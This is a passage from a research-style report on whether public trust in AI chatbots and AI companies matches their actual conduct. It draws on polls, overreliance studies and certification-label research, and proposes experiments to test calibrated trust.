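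The survey doesn't show whether the students' trust was deserved. On a scale from 1 to 5, students who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust in it 3.43 on average, and the others rated it 2.85. Good experiences may have raised the frequent users' trust, or people who trusted it from the start may have used it more. Students who said they understood how language models work trusted ChatGPT a little less than the rest (3.06 versus 3.35). Knowledge may have made them more careful, but the difference was barely statistically significant, and the students were judging their own understanding.

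Experts don't always adjust their trust to the danger either. Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 professional programmers and watched them work with Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The programmers trusted its routine code and its security-critical code to a similar degree. None mentioned security in their first instructions to the model, even though some had just described the relevant dangers in the interview. The study was small and had no comparison group, but it cites an earlier experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to think their code was secure.

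People can also have doubts and still not check. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted plausible false statements in a chatbot's answers. The 77 participants worked on three tasks, including planning a trip, with a search engine on the same screen. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, those who relied on the chatbot most copied whole paragraphs, skipped the work of understanding the task, and sometimes accepted false statements after hesitating over them. A warning that only made these users doubt the answers might have changed little.

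### Opinion polls about AI companies

Few people have seen an audit or read a safety framework, but most can say how much they trust AI companies. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). Only 8% had a great deal or quite a bit, 25% had some, and 59% had not too much or none, the same share as in August 2024.

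Confidence may have stayed level because people paid no attention to what companies did in those 18 months, or because good and bad news cancelled out. A question about all US companies can't show which explanation is right, or whether people who lost confidence in one company gained it in another.

Answers vary with the question and the country. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes a 2025 Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, in which 48% agreed that companies using AI could be trusted to protect their personal data. This result is much more favorable than Pew's, but respondents were judging data protection rather than responsible conduct in general, and the agree-or-disagree format tends to produce agreement.

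In Britain, YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that most people have a negative opinion of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five people aren't fans of the big AI firms. But dislike is different from distrust, since someone may dislike a company for making her job less secure and still expect it to keep her data safe.

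The same caution applies to polls about AI itself. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 US adults, in which 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life and only 9% were more excited than concerned. But 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and people might fear for their jobs because they think AI is competent.

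In November, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked Americans about the leaders of major AI companies as a single group, so even accurate results couldn't show whether people trust the more responsible leaders more.

### Using a product without trusting its maker

Many more people began using AI companies' products while confidence in the companies stayed low. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026) reports that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though Pew had changed the wording of the question. Some users rely on chatbots for serious matters, and 42% get medical advice from them.

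These figures don't prove that the same people use chatbots and distrust the companies. The 59% with little or no confidence in the companies could include all 51% who don't use chatbots and only 8% who do. YouGov (2026) provides stronger evidence of an overlap. In its February poll, 63% of Americans had used AI and 58% did not trust it much or at all, so at least 21% were in both groups. But only 23% used it regularly, and the trust question was about AI, not the companies behind it.

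Distrust keeps some people from using chatbots. In Pew's February survey, 54% of those who didn't use them gave concern about their personal information as a major reason, and 45% gave distrust of the chatbots' accuracy. Use and trust also go together across countries. A 2025 survey of 48,340 people, described in Stanford's report, found both unusually high in India, China and Nigeria. In most North American and European countries, about half of employees used AI regularly, and between 40% and 48% trusted it.

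Convenience partly explains why people use AI they don't trust. About three in five chatbot users in Pew's survey said that chatbots made them more productive. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), Americans most readily associated AI companies with practical qualities, such as helping people find information. A user can value this help, check the answers that matter and still think badly of the company. But the habit of using AI can become hard to break. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a survey of software engineers, most said they were careful about accepting AI output without review. But many turned to AI first when they needed help, and some said that if it were unavailable, they would delay their work until it was available again.

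Others have little choice about using AI. King's College London reports that 70% of 2,055 UK adults surveyed in June 2026 thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. An employee may have to use the assistant her employer bought, and search engines place unrequested AI summaries above their results. Yet 42% of those surveyed deliberately limited their use, largely because of privacy and security concerns. A company's number of users is therefore poor evidence that people trust it, and even weaker evidence that it deserves their trust.

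People also seem to distinguish between asking AI a question and giving it authority to act. In a December 2025 YouGov survey, 34% of UK adults used AI frequently, but only 18% trusted it to make decisions or take actions, and 72% would not trust it to act for them without approval. This distinction is sensible if checking an answer is easier than undoing a purchase.

### Labels and other assurances

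When users can't judge a company's conduct themselves, a certification label could show them that somebody else has. In a 2023 survey of 302 people by Scharowski and others, such a label increased participants' trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. The researchers also interviewed 12 people and found that labels could ease worries about privacy more readily than worries about the AI's performance.

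This shows that labels can change trust, but the change is desirable only if the label goes with better conduct. In research on older websites, the economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known privacy certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Users who trusted the seal would therefore have been worse off than users who ignored it. TRUSTe checked too little, so the seal was easy to get, and it appealed most to sites that needed to look respectable.

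People can also mistake a document's existence for a promise. In a 2014 Pew survey, 52% of American internet users wrongly believed that a company with a privacy policy would keep all the information it collected about them confidential. Such a policy may instead explain how the company shares that information. Users could likewise mistake the publication of a safety framework for proof that the company has agreed to strict limits.

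An experiment on AI labels should therefore test a meaningless assurance as well as a sound one. If a badge that any company can buy raises trust as much as a thorough audit does, people are responding to the appearance of evidence. If the audit raises trust much more, people can tell the difference, at least when someone explains how a company gets each one.

### Do people trust the better companies more?

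One poll allows a rough comparison between trust in particular companies and independent evidence about them. CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 people whether they trusted nine technology leaders to act responsibly. Lahiri (2026) reports in *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* that a majority distrusted each leader, from 65% for Microsoft's Satya Nadella to 81% for Palantir's Alex Karp. TechSpot, reporting what appears to be the same poll, describes the respondents as young people and gives the share who trusted each leader. The table compares four of these figures with the companies' scores in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which has a maximum score of 4.

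| Leader | Trusted by | Company's safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI) | 30% | 0.65 |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | 29% | 1.32 |
| Sundar Pichai (Google) | 26% | 2.01 |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | 24% | 2.66 |

For these four, the trust ranking is the exact reverse of the score ranking. OpenAI's Sam Altman is an exception, because he ranked above Musk in the poll and his company came second in the Index. With all five included, the rank correlation is −0.4, which means very little with so few companies.

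The table is weak evidence for other reasons too. The differences in trust are only a few percentage points, and respondents were judging famous people known for more than AI. The shares who trusted and distrusted each leader add up to about 100%, so people who had never heard of someone seem to have had no way to say so. This could have lowered Amodei's trust rating, since only 6% of American adults in Pew's survey used Anthropic's chatbot, compared with 44% for ChatGPT. The Index is also an imperfect measure of conduct. The poll gives no sign that trust follows the evidence, but it is too crude to rule that out.

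Someone who distrusted all AI companies equally would be roughly right about the average, since the nine companies in the Index average 1.27, a D+. But she would have no basis for choosing between them, and a company could not earn more of her trust by behaving better.

### How to test trust in companies

A better study could use fictional companies, because researchers would know which ones deserved trust. They could invent travel agencies, half of them honest and half secretly overcharging customers. Participants would see evidence about each agency and estimate the probability that it was honest. They would then decide how much of a £10 payment to risk on a booking with it, so they would have something to lose.

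The researchers would assign the evidence at random, using the rates in the table. The last column shows how confident a participant should be if she starts at 50% and updates by Bayes' rule.

| Evidence | Honest agencies with it | Dishonest agencies with it | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A badge that any agency can buy | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| A pledge that the agency wrote itself | 95% | 90% | 51% |
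| A clean report from a thorough audit | 95% | 10% | 90% |
| A bad report from the same audit | 5% | 90% | 5% |

Participants would learn how an agency gets each kind of evidence but not the percentages, because the aim is to test their judgement rather than their arithmetic. They therefore shouldn't be expected to answer exactly 90%. Their trust would count as well calibrated if the badge and the pledge hardly changed it, a clean audit raised it a lot and a bad audit lowered it sharply. The amounts they risked should follow the same pattern. If estimates typically varied by about 25 points from the average, comparing two groups of 500 people would usually reveal a difference of four or five points.

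Fictional agencies have no reputation or existing customers, so the study would also need real companies. It should check people's beliefs about these companies against specific conduct that outsiders have confirmed, not against an overall grade. Examples include whether a company trains on customers' chats unless they object, has published a safety framework, or has dropped a promise to pause. The researchers could ask a representative sample of 3,000 adults who use AI how likely it is that each of six companies has done each thing. For every pair of companies that differ on a point, they would count how often people gave the higher probability to the company that had done it, which would happen 50% of the time if people were guessing.

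The researchers would then show a random half of the participants the confirmed record and ask everyone how far they trusted each company with a particular task, such as keeping questions about their health private. Some participants should also see an irrelevant fact, such as the size of the company's offices, which should not change their trust. Everyone could then choose a free month's subscription from any of the six companies. If the record changed people's stated trust but not their choice, convenience or habit probably mattered more to them. The researchers should separately analyse people whose employers choose their AI tools, because their everyday use reveals little about whom they trust.

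For the hardest test, the researchers would later survey the same people every few months and wait for one of the companies to break a promise or pass a demanding audit. After a confirmed breach, trust in that company should fall more than trust in its rivals, especially for tasks that depend on the promise. If trust in all six fell equally, people would be reacting to bad news about AI in general, and companies that had kept their promises would lose trust too.
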